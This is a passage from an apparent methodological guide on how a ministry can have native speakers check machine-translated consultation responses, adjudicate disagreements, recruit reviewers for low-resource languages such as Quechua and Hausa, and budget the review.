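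A third reader looks only at the items on which two reviewers split, 6 out of 100 in the earlier example, which is much less work than rereading everything. The third reader should read the source response first and then see both answers and the reasons for them, without names. This does not catch errors that both reviewers missed, but the results can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. Suppose the third reader confirms 2 of each reviewer's 3 unshared flags, and the 2 shared flags are also right. Each reviewer then found 4 real errors, 2 of them the same, which suggests 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8 errors in total. They found 6 between them, so about 2 remain. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough, and it will usually be too low because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

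In discussion, the two reviewers explain their answers and try to agree. This can bring out information that a vote would miss, such as a local meaning that only one of them knows. But the more senior or confident reviewer may simply win, so both should write down their reasons before they talk.

Dahlberg and his co-authors had two native speakers per language independently code the answers of the same 500 people. The two coders then discussed the cases where they had differed most, about 300 in each language, and agreed on a joint coding. On the remaining cases, kappa ranged from 0.70 in Polish to 0.99 in Russian. Because these figures exclude the most divergent 60% of the material, they don't show how reliably a native speaker codes a typical answer. The paper charts agreement on the difficult cases separately. The ministry should publish one figure for all doubly reviewed items, calculated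 before any discussion.

### Having a second expert revise the marks

In re-annotation, a second person can delete, change or add to the first person's marks. Riley and colleagues tested this on news translations, nearly all of them produced by machines. Three professional translators independently marked the errors in each document. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. None of them knew whose marks they were revising.

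Translators who revised a colleague's error marks deleted 25% of them in Chinese-to-English translations and 21% in English-to-German ones, and changed another 13% and 12%. They also marked new errors equal to 59% and 55% of the original number, compared with 30% and 41% for translators revising their own marks. Most of the benefit of revision seems to come from finding missed errors.

To test whether the revised marks were better, Riley and colleagues compared annotations by people who had not worked on each other's marks. The overlap between the marked text, scored from 0 to 1, was higher when both annotations had been revised. It rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 in Chinese-to-English and from about 0.34 to 0.39 in English-to-German. Marking more text can raise this score alone, but agreement on which of two translations was better also rose, from 0.53 to 0.57 in Chinese-to-English and from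 0.57 to 0.65 in English-to-German. Revision by a different person helped more than revision by the original annotator in six of the eight comparisons possible from the paper's results, though the differences were mostly small.

Even after revision, experts marked largely different stretches of text. The study didn't test voting or discussion, so it can't show which procedure is best. Its translators left some planted false errors in place, which suggests a second person will sometimes accept a colleague's mistake.

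Re-annotation is most useful when the ministry wants to find as many errors as possible before quoting or correcting responses. It should come after two independent reviews, because the revised marks can't show how well reviewers agree when they work independently. If the error rate includes errors found in a second pass, every language needs the same number of passes. Otherwise, the language reviewed the most times will appear to have the worst translations.

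### The TRAPD model from survey research

Survey researchers have long used teams to settle disagreements about questionnaires. Their best-known model is TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Janet Harkness developed it, and the European Social Survey uses it.

At least two translators translate the questionnaire separately. They then go through their versions question by question with a reviewer who knows both the language and survey design. An adjudicator decides anything still unresolved. The team tests the questionnaire on a small group of people and records its choices and the reasons for them.

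The ministry can follow almost the same order: two blind reviews, a discussion of the items where the reviewers differ, a third reader for any they can't resolve, and a written record. Pretesting corresponds to the pilot of the rubric. The model also gives each person a clear role, so reviewers know before the meeting who will decide if they can't agree.

The adjudicator also needs the option of leaving a disagreement unresolved. A questionnaire needs a single wording so that everyone answers the same question, but a review of public input doesn't have to choose one reading of every response.

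### Who should decide

In SEATauBench, Nguyen and colleagues report that four Indonesian translations were first marked as major errors by reviewers, then accepted in adjudication because the software converts those values back. A reviewer who sees only a spreadsheet of translations can't easily know that. Someone who understood the software was better placed to decide, even if their Indonesian was worse.

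Some disagreements are about meaning rather than software, and settling them takes a native speaker. The Indonesian reviewers, for example, also found a translation that confused a gift card with a credit card, and this stayed a major error. The ministry can likewise have native speakers decide what the response and the translation mean, and have an analyst who knows what the ministry will report decide whether the difference changes a count. The analyst may therefore change a rating from major to minor, but may not overrule native speakers on questions of meaning, such as whether *bahala na kayo* was polite.

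The people who built the pipeline shouldn't make the final decisions about its errors. The paper gives reasons for the decisions in its language review but doesn't name the adjudicator, which makes them harder to assess. When a response touches on a political conflict, the ministry can have one native speaker from each side decide jointly, as in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue.

Adjudication can also bias the error rate downward if it covers only the errors that reviewers reported, because the adjudicator can then remove errors but not add any. The language decisions described in the SEATauBench paper all ended in acceptance or a minor rating. Each may well be correct, but the ministry should mix some items that both reviewers passed into the adjudicator's queue. If the adjudicator finds major errors in 2 of 20 such items, the reviewers are probably missing many errors.

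### When to keep both readings

Some disagreements remain even after careful discussion between people who know the dialect. Suppose a whole response reads *Kayo na ang bahala*, roughly "I leave it to you." One reviewer reads it as trust in the ministry, and the other thinks the person has given up. The response contains nothing else to support either reading, and only its writer could say which is right.

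In that case the ministry should keep both readings, because a vote would make the result look more certain than it is. James also argues that in subjective tasks, preserving disagreement can be better than forcing a single answer, because the disagreement reflects real differences in how people understand a text. The ministry shouldn't keep both when the disagreement comes from carelessness or an unclear rubric, which it can fix, or from a reviewer not knowing the dialect.

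Keeping both readings produces a range instead of a single count. If 30 Filipino responses clearly leave the decision to officials and another 10 may do so, the count is between 30 and 40. The error rate becomes a range too, as it does when reviewers can't judge some items. If reviewers of 120 Filipino items agree on 9 major errors and can't settle 4 others, the rate in the sample is between 7.5% and 10.8%. Counting each disputed item as half an error gives 9.2%, which is convenient for a chart but hides the range. Nobody should quote a disputed response as an example of either view.

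If reviewers disagree about how to read a large share of the responses in one language, that is itself a finding. The question may have been unclear in that language, or people may have answered politely without saying what they thought.

### What to log

The log should let someone who wasn't there follow each decision and reverse it if necessary. It needs an entry for every item that two reviewers checked, including those they agreed on, because the agreement figures depend on both agreements and disagreements. The entry below is an invented example.

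| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item and versions | Filipino response 412, second version of the rubric, third version of the theme list |
| Reviewers | F2, from Manila, and F5, from Davao |
| First answers, with times | F2: "Leave the decision to health officials", 50 seconds. F5: no theme fits, 75 seconds |
| Reasons | F2: "An ordinary way of trusting someone with a task." F5: "Too short for someone who trusts them. Sounds fed up." |
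| Cause of disagreement | Ambiguous text |
| Procedure and decision | Discussion, then third reader F7, who kept both readings |
| Effect on results | Counted in the range for that theme, not available for quotation |
| Follow-up | Check other responses that consist only of this phrase |

The log can identify reviewers by code instead of name, but it should include the variety of the language each reviewer speaks, or nobody will be able to check for dialect mismatch later. The reason for each decision can be one sentence, as long as it mentions the words or facts that settled the disagreement.

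The final decision should go into a new field, not replace the first answers. Nguyen and colleagues similarly kept approved corrections separate from the translations they had tested, so the corrections didn't change the material behind the published results. If the ministry overwrites F2's and F5's answers with F7's decision, anyone who later calculates agreement from the file will wrongly find that the two always agreed.

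## Recruiting reviewers for low-resource languages and dialects

The ministry can easily find second and third readers for Spanish, but it may struggle to find even one for Quechua. Researchers can leave out a language they can't review, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Malay and Lao in SEATauBench because they didn't have enough native speakers. But if the ministry leaves out Quechua, it ignores 100 people who answered its questions, so it should start looking for reviewers before the consultation opens.

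### Why few people qualify

A reviewer has to read both the language or dialect participants wrote in and the output language, understand the subject, and be someone participants would accept. Each requirement rules people out, so even a language with tens of millions of speakers, such as Malay, can have too few reviewers.

Some fluent speakers rarely read their own language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, seven Fongbe evaluators rated their speaking at 4.6 out of 5 on average, but their reading at 3.0 and writing at 2.0, because few people learn to write Fongbe at school. Such speakers can still be good reviewers if a colleague reads the responses aloud. Only four of the study's six Hausa evaluators were native speakers.

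The output language can limit recruitment just as much. Most bilingual Quechua speakers know Spanish, but the ministry's pipeline produces English. If a translator puts the theme list into Spanish once, reviewers can choose themes without knowing English. To review the pipeline's English translations, they would need each one translated into Spanish. An error could then come from the pipeline or from the Spanish translation, so the translator should recheck every item the reviewer rejects.

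The last two requirements can conflict. For example, a receptionist at a local clinic knows what patients mean when they complain about the chatbot, but some of the patients' other complaints may be about the receptionist.

### What African-language evaluations found

Wang, Adelani and colleagues (*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, 2023) collected human ratings of translations involving African languages. They wanted at least two bilingual native speakers per language pair, each with a university degree. They kept only 13 of the pairs they started with because they couldn't find enough evaluators for the rest. They also describe an earlier WMT dataset that covers 46 African language pairs but has only one annotator per translation, so nobody can measure agreement between annotators.

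Money can be as much of a constraint as recruitment. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) limited its human evaluation to five African languages because of cost. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues had people evaluate only half of the 30 language pairs.

Two native speakers may disagree about the quality of a translation. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected two native speakers for each of 13 language pairs to score machine translations, mostly of news, from 0 to 100. Both evaluators for each language pair scored 300 of the same translations. The rank correlation between their scores ranged from 0.11 for Zulu to 0.78 for Kikuyu, with Hausa at 0.48.

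Li and his co-authors suspected that one of the two evaluators in both Zulu and Igbo was better than the other. For each language, they kept only the annotations of the evaluator whose scores agreed more with an automatic metric. After further filtering, about 1,900 Zulu and 1,500 Igbo annotations remained for training their own metric, compared with at least 4,400 in each of the other training languages.

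The evidence against the rejected evaluators was weak. For Zulu, the correlations with the metric were nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.27. The Zulu translations also tended to be good, and when most items deserve similar scores, even careful people will rank them differently. For the ministry, this method would also be circular, because it would select reviewers for agreeing with the software they are meant to check. Testing both reviewers on planted errors is a better way to choose between them.

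Published agreement figures can also overstate how consistent the reviewers were. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between evaluators' ratings of meaning, but only after discarding translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points. That may be reasonable when building training data, but in a review of public input it would exclude the responses that are hardest to interpret.

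### Where to look, and the bias each source brings

| Source of reviewers | Main advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | Practice in careful reading and confidentiality | They favour formal language and may mentally tidy what people wrote |
| Crowd platforms | Fast recruitment in large languages | They have few people in small languages, and some rush |
| Universities | Knowledge of grammar and dialects | Reviewers are often young, urban and highly educated |
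| Diaspora groups | Strong command of the output language | Years abroad can leave people unfamiliar with new slang and local institutions, and their politics may differ from those at home |
| Community organisations | Knowledge of local speech and problems | They may campaign on the issue or know the participants |
| Research networks | Experience of annotating low-resource languages | Members may be unusually interested in, or hopeful about, language technology |

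Recruitment can skew heavily toward young people. All the annotators for *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), which covers six Indian languages, were aged 17 to 22 and proficient in English. They may judge a news translation very well but miss what a 70-year-old farmer means by an old-fashioned expression.

The main worry with crowd platforms is quality. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) cites earlier research that recommended professional evaluators because crowdworkers' ratings correlated poorly with theirs. But paying professional rates doesn't help if the language has no professional translators.

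Masakhane is the best-known research network for African languages. Its members build datasets and translation systems for their own languages, and many of them worked on AfriMTE. Such a network can often reach people that a translation agency can't. But its members' enthusiasm for technology might make them overlook more errors, as the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests.

Reviewers also need to be independent of the pipeline. *AFRIDOC-MT* mostly used translators who had helped create its dataset. That made recruiting easier, but people may prefer output that resembles their own work. *AfriWOZ* (2022), a set of dialogues in African languages, instead used Slack to recruit native speakers who had not worked on the translations or the models.

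The ministry should recruit its two reviewers from different sources, because no source is neutral. A professional translator and a community health worker, for example, are likely to miss different things. If the participants are emigrants, as some of the ministry's Hausa speakers may be, a reviewer from the diaspora could be the closest match.

### What native speakers found in FLORES

Even professional translation with formal quality checks can go wrong. Researchers test translation systems with FLORES, a collection of English sentences translated into more than 200 languages. Professional translators produced the translations, and independent reviewers checked that they met a 90% quality standard.

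*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) describes how native speakers reviewed the FLORES dataset again. They corrected 632 of the 997 Hausa sentences in one part of the dataset and 70 of the 1,012 in the other. They also corrected about a fifth of the isiZulu sentences, and 6% to 8% of those they checked in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga.

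Many of the Hausa sentences were incoherent. Several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's, so Abdulmumin and his co-authors suspect someone used machine translation. Few whole sentences matched, and Google Translate may have changed since, so this isn't proof. In one case, the organisation name Planned Parenthood had become *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents". Many other corrections were less serious, such as restoring the special letters of the Hausa alphabet.

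The corrected files are now public, but they cover only four languages. Users of the dataset had also complained that its translations into Moroccan and three other Arabic dialects were nearly identical to standard Arabic, and that some supposedly Cantonese text was Mandarin.

Text collected automatically from the web can be worse. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and others, which found wrong and misaligned translations in many web datasets for low-resource languages. In the Hausa and Fongbe study, a check of 50 sentence pairs from its web data found Chinese text labelled as Fongbe.

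A translation firm's quality certificate therefore isn't enough. The ministry should test prospective reviewers itself, including those the firm supplies.

### Screening candidates

Native speakers don't automatically know how to use a rating scale. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) had three people rate 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. The two trained evaluators, a linguist and a native researcher, had a kappa of 0.67, but agreement with an untrained native speaker was only 0.13. The paper attributes this to different interpretations of the scale, which doesn't mean that the untrained speaker misunderstood the text. Rejecting such a reviewer before explaining the rubric would be a mistake.

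Wang and colleagues had every evaluator annotate 20 practice examples and then discuss the differences. Li and colleagues used a stricter test of 22 translations, two of which were repeats. They looked for contradictions, such as a score below 80 with no error marked, and for repeats scored at least 5 points apart. Then they chose the two best candidates for each language, requiring that the pair's scores be less than 20 points apart more than 80% of the time.

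That last rule is risky for public input. Two Hausa candidates from the same Nigerian city may agree with each other and disagree with a third from Niger, who may be the only one who understands responses from people who grew up in Niger. The rule also didn't prevent the very low correlation in Zulu. If nearly every translation deserves a high score, two people can easily stay within 20 points of each other.

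The ministry could use a test of about 20 items, which most people can finish in an hour:

1. The candidate reads five responses in the relevant variety and explains in a voice message what each person wants. At least one response mixes languages.
2. The candidate judges twelve translations, six of which contain a subtle planted error, such as missing sarcasm.
3. The candidate judges three of those translations again, in a different order.

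The test for reviewers needs an answer key, which is difficult to write if nobody at the ministry reads Quechua. The ministry could pay three Quechua speakers to write sample responses and explain in Spanish what they meant by each one. These speakers shouldn't then take the test.

The voice messages help detect candidates who paste responses into a translation tool and report the result. The ministry can also run the same responses through several tools and look for mistakes that also appear in the candidate's translation, as Abdulmumin and colleagues did. Matching correct translations don't show that the candidate used a tool, since a simple sentence may have only one obvious translation. A short call is even better, because the candidate can read an unfamiliar response aloud and answer questions about it. Software that claims to detect machine-written text is a poor substitute, since it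 can misclassify the careful English of someone writing in a second language.

Reviewers who pass screening may still do poor work later, so the ministry can keep planting errors throughout the review. *AfriWOZ* similarly planted identical samples among the real ones to check whether its evaluators were credible.

### Matching dialects, spellings and mixed languages

Asking candidates whether they speak Arabic is too vague, because someone who speaks Moroccan Arabic at home may have done all their reading in standard Arabic. It is better to ask where they grew up, where else they have lived and which varieties they read without effort, and then show them a response in each of those varieties. The ministry can use their answers to match reviewers to strongly dialectal responses, as Keleg and colleagues recommend.

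The ministry can assign Quechua responses to reviewers by region if it asked respondents where they were from. Otherwise, the first reviewer can sort the responses and leave any in an unfamiliar variety for someone else. The ministry shouldn't pay reviewers less for items they mark "cannot judge", because that would encourage them to guess.

Many people also write their language without following a standard. Hausa writers often replace *ƙ* with a plain *k*, so *ƙara* (which can mean "complaint") looks the same as *kara* ("cornstalk"). In Fongbe, words for "harvest", "build" and "neck" differ only in their tone marks. Some Quechua writers use three vowels and others five. A reviewer who learned one system at school may treat the other as a mistake, or even as a sign that the writer is uneducated. Reading the response aloud usually helps.

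Reviewers should see the original spelling. If software "corrects" the text first, it may choose the wrong word and remove the evidence of the error. The log should record cases where the spelling allows two meanings, because choosing the less likely meaning may need different handling from misreading a clear sentence.

When a response mixes two languages, its reviewer needs to know both. Hausa speakers from Nigeria often mix in English, while those from Niger may use French. A Nigerian reviewer who doesn't know French could understand all the Hausa in a response from Niger and still miss the complaint if it is in French.

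### When reviewers may know the participants

Suppose one of the invented Quechua responses says, "The nurse who came in March laughed when the machine didn't understand my mother." It contains no names, but a reviewer from the same community might know the nurse, the mother and the participant. This is more likely the more closely the reviewer's dialect matches the participant's.

The ministry should tell participants that people will read their responses, and should remove names, addresses and exact dates before review. Software often removes these details badly in low-resource languages, so someone from outside the community may have to check a list of capitalised words and numbers. Removing too much can hide the meaning, such as whether a complaint is about a nurse or a mayor.

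It also helps to choose reviewers who speak the right variety but live in another town. They can sign a confidentiality agreement, work without downloading files and return any response whose writer they recognise so that someone else can review it. If nobody can review a response safely, it should stay unreviewed.

People may blame reviewers for a finding about their community, or press them to reveal who said what. Replacing a reviewer's name with a code such as "Q1" gives little protection if people know that the ministry hired only one Quechua speaker. In that case, the ministry may have to keep the reviewer's language variety and individual decisions out of the public log and show them to an independent auditor instead.

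Fair credit is therefore more complicated than printing everyone's name. The AfriMTE paper has 58 authors, presumably including many of the people who rated translations, and authorship matters to researchers. By contrast, *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) identifies its annotators only as A1 to A3, and none of them is an author. Once reviewers have seen what the ministry plans to publish, it can let each of them choose public credit, a private reference or anonymity. Whatever they choose, it should pay them for screening and training as well as for the review.

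### What to do with one reviewer or none

If the ministry finds only one qualified reviewer, that person should still review the sample blind. A second reading a week or two later will catch some slips, as it did for the translators in Riley and colleagues' study, but it won't catch errors on words the reviewer has always misunderstood. The ministry can report how often the reviewer's two answers matched, but it shouldn't present this as agreement between reviewers.

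The other options vary in what they can catch.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker of a related variety | Missing sentences and wrong subjects | Local idioms, and familiar words with a different meaning |
| Asking participants to confirm the output | Differences from what the writer meant | Errors affecting people who don't reply, or who agree out of politeness |
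| Back-translation | Garbled or missing text | Errors that disappear when the text is translated back |
| A second machine translation | Responses that two systems understand differently | Mistakes both systems make |
| A model judge | Some serious mistranslations | Lost tone, and errors in languages the model barely knows |

The ministry could also recruit scholars who learned the language as adults. *Back-Translation Still Matters* used native speakers to rank translations into Odia, but language experts for Sanskrit, which has very few native speakers. Two annotators ranked a pair of systems in the same order 73% of the time for Odia and 67% for Sanskrit, compared with 50% expected by chance in both languages. The study had only three annotators per language, so the difference is weak evidence about native speakers in general. An expert in classical texts may also not know how people complain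 about a clinic, so the ministry shouldn't call this native-speaker review.

Participants know best what they meant, but many may not read English. A bilingual interviewer can phone them, explain the machine's interpretation in their language and ask what is wrong with it. This question invites more criticism than asking whether the interpretation is right. The calls require contact details and consent, so they aren't possible in an anonymous consultation. Some people will have changed their minds, so the interviewer should ask what they meant when they wrote the response.

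### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. It is popular because it seems to let people check a language they can't read. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a test of bias in Indian languages, considered only machine-translated sentences whose back-translation scored above 0.75 for similarity to the English original. Native speakers then rated a random sample of these in each of seven languages. Their ratings cover only sentences that passed the filter, and can't show what the filter wrongly let through elsewhere or how many good translations it removed.

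That method started from English, so anyone who reads English could compare the two versions. The ministry starts from Quechua and would end up with two Quechua texts, which it can't compare without a Quechua reader. Software can score their similarity, but the ministry would again be relying on a model that may handle Quechua poorly.

Back-translation can also hide a mistake, as the Planned Parenthood example shows. A literal translation of *Iyayen Tsararru* gives "planned parents", which looks close to the original even though Hausa readers would probably not recognise the organisation. *Bahala na kayo* has the same problem in the other direction. Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong, because it rarely reproduces an idiom's original wording.

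A second English translation from a different system is more useful here, because an English reader can compare the two versions and set aside responses where they differ on what the person wants. Agreement between the versions is weak evidence that they are accurate, since both systems may have learned from similar data and may both turn anger into politeness.

### Using a model judge

Model judges are less reliable in some low-resource languages than in others. In the study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored translations without a human translation to compare with, and its scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.40 in Hausa and 0.70 in Kikuyu. This came close to the agreement between the two human evaluators, whose scores had correlations of only 0.48 and 0.78 with each other. But an automatic metric that Li and colleagues trained had a correlation of only 0.24 in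 Emakhuwa, a Mozambican language that its underlying model hadn't covered. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that most systems submitted to WMT's 2025 metrics task had correlations below 0.4 on African languages.

These tests mainly involved translation into African languages. *AFRIDOC-MT* skipped human evaluation for translation into English on the grounds that automatic metrics were reliable enough in that direction. That is encouraging for the ministry, but the paper's texts covered health and technology, where tone matters less than in a complaint.

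A judge can still help a reviewer decide what to look at. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026) used one of Li and colleagues' metrics to flag low-scoring human translations into Amharic. Many of the flags were false alarms, but people who checked them found and corrected a few real errors. Without someone to check the flagged responses, the ministry could not tell which were wrong.

### When to call a language unverified

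The ministry should call a language unverified if no qualified reader of the variety has compared a random sample of the responses with the output. This applies even if it has combined several weaker methods, because a second translation and a model judge can both miss the same loss of irony. If one qualified person has reviewed the sample, the report can say "checked by one reviewer" and explain that agreement between reviewers is unknown.

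Sometimes a reviewer can check only some of the responses in a language. If the ministry's only Quechua reviewer can read 60 of the 100 responses, the ministry should report an error rate for those 60 and mark the other 40 as unverified. It can't assume the same rate applies to the 40, because they are in varieties that the reviewer doesn't know and that the pipeline may not handle well.

Unverified responses should stay in the overall count, with a note. In the invented consultation, the 100 Quechua responses can't change any overall percentage by more than half a point, however many errors the pipeline made. But the ministry shouldn't quote the translations, compare Quechua speakers with other groups or publish claims about what Quechua speakers want. It can say how many people responded in Quechua, that a machine translated their answers and that nobody has yet checked the result. A reviewer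 can check it later if the ministry keeps the original responses and has permission to share them.

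## What review costs and how to divide a budget

The ministry has to pay for reviewers' readings and for the training and checks that make those readings comparable. Published times and prices help estimate the cost, but most are for simpler tasks than the four-step protocol.

### Measured times

The translation times in the table come from *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), which timed professional translators as they marked errors in German translations of English texts. The other times come from the two UK evaluations of consultation tools.

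| Task | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking themes that software has already ticked, in English | 19 seconds (median) | Incubator for AI |
| Reading responses to check the list of themes | 96 seconds (users reported an average of 160 minutes per 100) | Department for Transport |
| Marking and scoring errors in a translated passage of about 18 words | 58 seconds | Zouhar and colleagues |
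| Analysing responses by hand, compared with using the tool | 4.5 minutes more (estimated 15,000 hours over 200,000 responses) | Department for Transport |

The 19-second figure is low partly because reviewers who agreed with the machine only had to save its answer. The 96-second figure varied widely between users. Some needed 45 minutes per 100 responses and others 5 hours, and discussing whether to change a theme could take significant time.

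Medians are risky for budgeting because the ministry has to pay for the slow items too. Kocmi and colleagues reported a median of 34 seconds per passage, while the table gives 58 seconds, probably a mean, for what appear to be the same annotations.

This section assumes 3 minutes per reading for the full protocol, which may be too little. The transport department's tool has processed 200,000 responses totalling 8 million words, or about 40 words each. That is roughly twice the length of the 18-word passages, so judging the translation alone could take nearly 2 minutes. The reviewer must also write a sentence about what the person wants and choose themes. The ministry should time the pilot and give more weight to the later items, because Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators gained most of their speed in the first 15% of their work.

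### What reviewers charge

US interpreters and translators earned a median of $28.93 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-3091.00*, a tenth earn $17.82 or less and a tenth earn $49.84 or more. These are employees' wages. Freelancers usually need to charge more, because they buy their own insurance and aren't paid for the hours they spend looking for work.

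Agencies charge by the word. For translation into English, the table compares the prices in Global Language Strategies' *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2024) with those of Linguistica, an agency on a South Carolina state contract.

| Language | Global Language Strategies | Linguistica |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | $0.18 | $0.08 |
| Arabic | $0.25 | $0.10 |
| Filipino (listed as Tagalog, or under "other") | $0.25 | $0.15 |
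| Hausa and Quechua | Not listed | $0.15, if available |

Prices differ more between the two agencies for the same language than between languages at either agency, so it's worth getting several quotes. An agency with a low price for unlisted languages may not have a Quechua translator.

Checking a translation isn't necessarily cheaper than producing one. Language Link's *Pricing Sheet* (2025) lists both at $0.29 a word for urgent work in Washington State. Pew Research Center saved money by having translators code answers in the original language, which cost about a quarter as much as full translation.

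The closest figures for Quechua are for interpreting. *Employment situation of indigenous language interpreters in Peru* (Saldaña Berrú, Nerio Jáuregui and Sagástegui Toribio, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who worked across five languages. A Quechua court interpreter charged 250 to 300 soles an hour (roughly $70 to $85, assuming 3.6 soles to the dollar), while an Aymara speaker who mediated between mining companies and communities charged 45. Others worked for nothing or received only expenses, and one never got the fee a municipality had agreed to pay. Such low pay should not be used to set a fair rate. The interviewees came from a national register of more than 700 interpreters and translators in 38 indigenous languages, which would be a good place for the ministry to start recruiting.

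The examples below use invented rates of $40 an hour for Spanish and English, $50 for Arabic and Filipino, and $80 for Hausa and Quechua.

### The cost model

For each language,

cost = (readings × minutes per reading ÷ 60 + fixed hours) × hourly rate

A reading is one person reviewing one item, so an item with two reviewers counts as two readings. The fixed hours cover recruitment, training, calibration and adjudication.

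Suppose the ministry reviews 120 items in each of Spanish, Arabic, Filipino and Hausa, and all 100 in Quechua. Reading these 580 items twice, at 3 minutes per reading, takes 58 hours. Ten fixed hours for each of the five languages add 50, so the whole review takes 108 hours and costs $6,440.

Ten fixed hours are used up quickly. Testing three candidates for an hour each takes 3 hours, and briefing the two who pass takes 2. Those two reviewers each spend an hour on 20 pilot responses and about 40 minutes on 40 calibration pairs. That leaves 1 hour and 40 minutes for adjudication, enough for a third reader to spend 5 minutes on each of 20 disputed items. The ten hours don't include the time ministry staff spend finding candidates or writing the test, which could easily exceed another ten hours for Quechua.

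Agencies have fixed costs too. Accent on Languages' *Attachment to Contract Agreement/Purchase Order* (2022) sets a minimum charge of $100 per language for jobs in several languages.

Giving only 30 items per language a second reading cuts the number of readings from 1,160 to 730 and the reading time from 58 hours to 36.5. Total time falls by only 20%, to 86.5 hours, because the fixed hours stay the same. This design costs $5,170, or about $6,600 if each reading takes 5 minutes instead of 3.

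Paying reviewers by the word could cost much more than paying them by the hour. At Language Link's price for urgent work, 730 readings of 40 words each would cost about $8,500, while the reading time would cost about $2,200 at the invented hourly rates. Hourly pay also gives reviewers less reason to rush than a fixed price per item does.

For comparison, the Department for Transport puts the cost of a medium-sized consultation, with about 15,000 responses, at £80,000 to £100,000. It estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of that. These are rough estimates, but even the smallest saving, £40,000, would pay for this review several times over.

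### More items or more readers

With 240 Arabic readings to spend, the ministry could have one person read each of 240 items or two people read each of 120. For estimating an error rate, 240 items is usually the better choice, because a second reading of the same response partly repeats what the first one showed. If the ministry averages the two reviewers' answers, the margin of error is wider than with 240 single readings by a factor of

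√(1 + kappa)

where kappa is the agreement between the reviewers. With an error rate of 4% and a kappa of 0.5, the margin is about 2.5 points for 240 single readings and 3.0 for 120 double ones.

The same seems to hold for ranking translation systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies with one rating per item gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

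The formula assumes that reviewers' mistakes are random. If the only Arabic reviewer is too strict, having that person read more items won't correct the error. The ministry can guard against this by dividing the 120 items at random between two people, so that each reads 45 alone and both read the other 30. This takes 150 readings, the same number as the cheaper design, and shows whether one person flags far more than the other.

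Other studies support using many more readers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models using seven datasets of human ratings. It found that, with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the results more reproducible than rating more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rises when the simulation also accounts for each rater's habits. On one measure, the number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset about toxic comments.

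These studies need to measure, among other things, how much people vary. A ministry doesn't need 100 opinions to check whether "not" disappeared from a translation, but it might want ten Filipino readers for each of a dozen responses like *Kayo na ang bahala*, to learn how widely people disagree about them. At 3 minutes each, those 120 readings would take 6 hours.

### Another language, more depth or a targeted search

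Leaving out Quechua would save $1,600 in the design where two people read every item. That would buy 40 hours of Spanish review, enough to read 800 more items once each, and narrow the Spanish margin of error from about 2.5 points to 0.8. This would be a poor use of the money, because the ministry would get a more precise estimate of an already low Spanish error rate but no estimate for Quechua, where the pipeline misreads two responses in five.

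Until every language has had a basic check, money is usually better spent on checking another language than on checking one more thoroughly. The exception is when the ministry has to make a decision that depends on a precise figure, such as whether to publish separate results for Arabic speakers. It may then have to leave another language unverified and say so.

A targeted search takes the least reviewer time per error found. In the earlier invented example, 7.5% of all Filipino responses had errors, compared with 30% of those that software had flagged. At 3 minutes per reading, finding one error takes about 40 minutes in a random sample and 10 minutes among the flagged responses. If a reviewer searches for *bahala*, spends a minute on each of the 90 responses that contain it, and finds 60 errors, each error takes a minute and a half to find.

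The search works best after the random sample, since the ministry may not know that *bahala* causes trouble until a reviewer comes across it. The ministry should hold back a couple of review hours per language and decide how to use them after seeing the first results.

### Machine pre-marking

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether marking suspected errors in advance saves time. They used a system built on GPT-4 and designed to mark too much rather than too little. Translators corrected its marks and then scored each passage.

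When annotators started from the machine's marks, the time per passage fell from 58 seconds to 52. The paper emphasises a larger saving, from 71 seconds to 31 per marked error, but that mostly reflects the machine's own marks. Passages ended up with 1.63 marked errors, compared with 0.45 when annotators worked alone. The ministry pays for each response a person reviews, however many marks it contains. If a typical response is as long as two passages, pre-marking would save about 12 seconds per reading, or about two and a half hours over 730 readings, worth less than $150.

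Pre-marking made annotators more consistent, raising the correlation between two annotators' scores from 0.38 to 0.53. Some of that agreement could come from anchoring, because they had all seen marks from the same system. The researchers found no sign that annotators became less careful over time. When they scrambled part of a translation and left it unmarked, annotators with AI help marked the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those without it, though scrambled words are easier to notice than a change of tone.

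A second proposal saves more by skipping passages in which the software finds no errors. These made up 24% of the passages, so skipping them would save almost a quarter of the budget, and it would have changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. This is fine for ranking systems, but an error rate also has to include the mistakes that software misses, and annotators found at least one error in 12% of the passages that the software had passed. The ministry could have people review a random half of the responses that the software passes and count each one twice. This would still save about 12% of the reading if the software passes a similar share.

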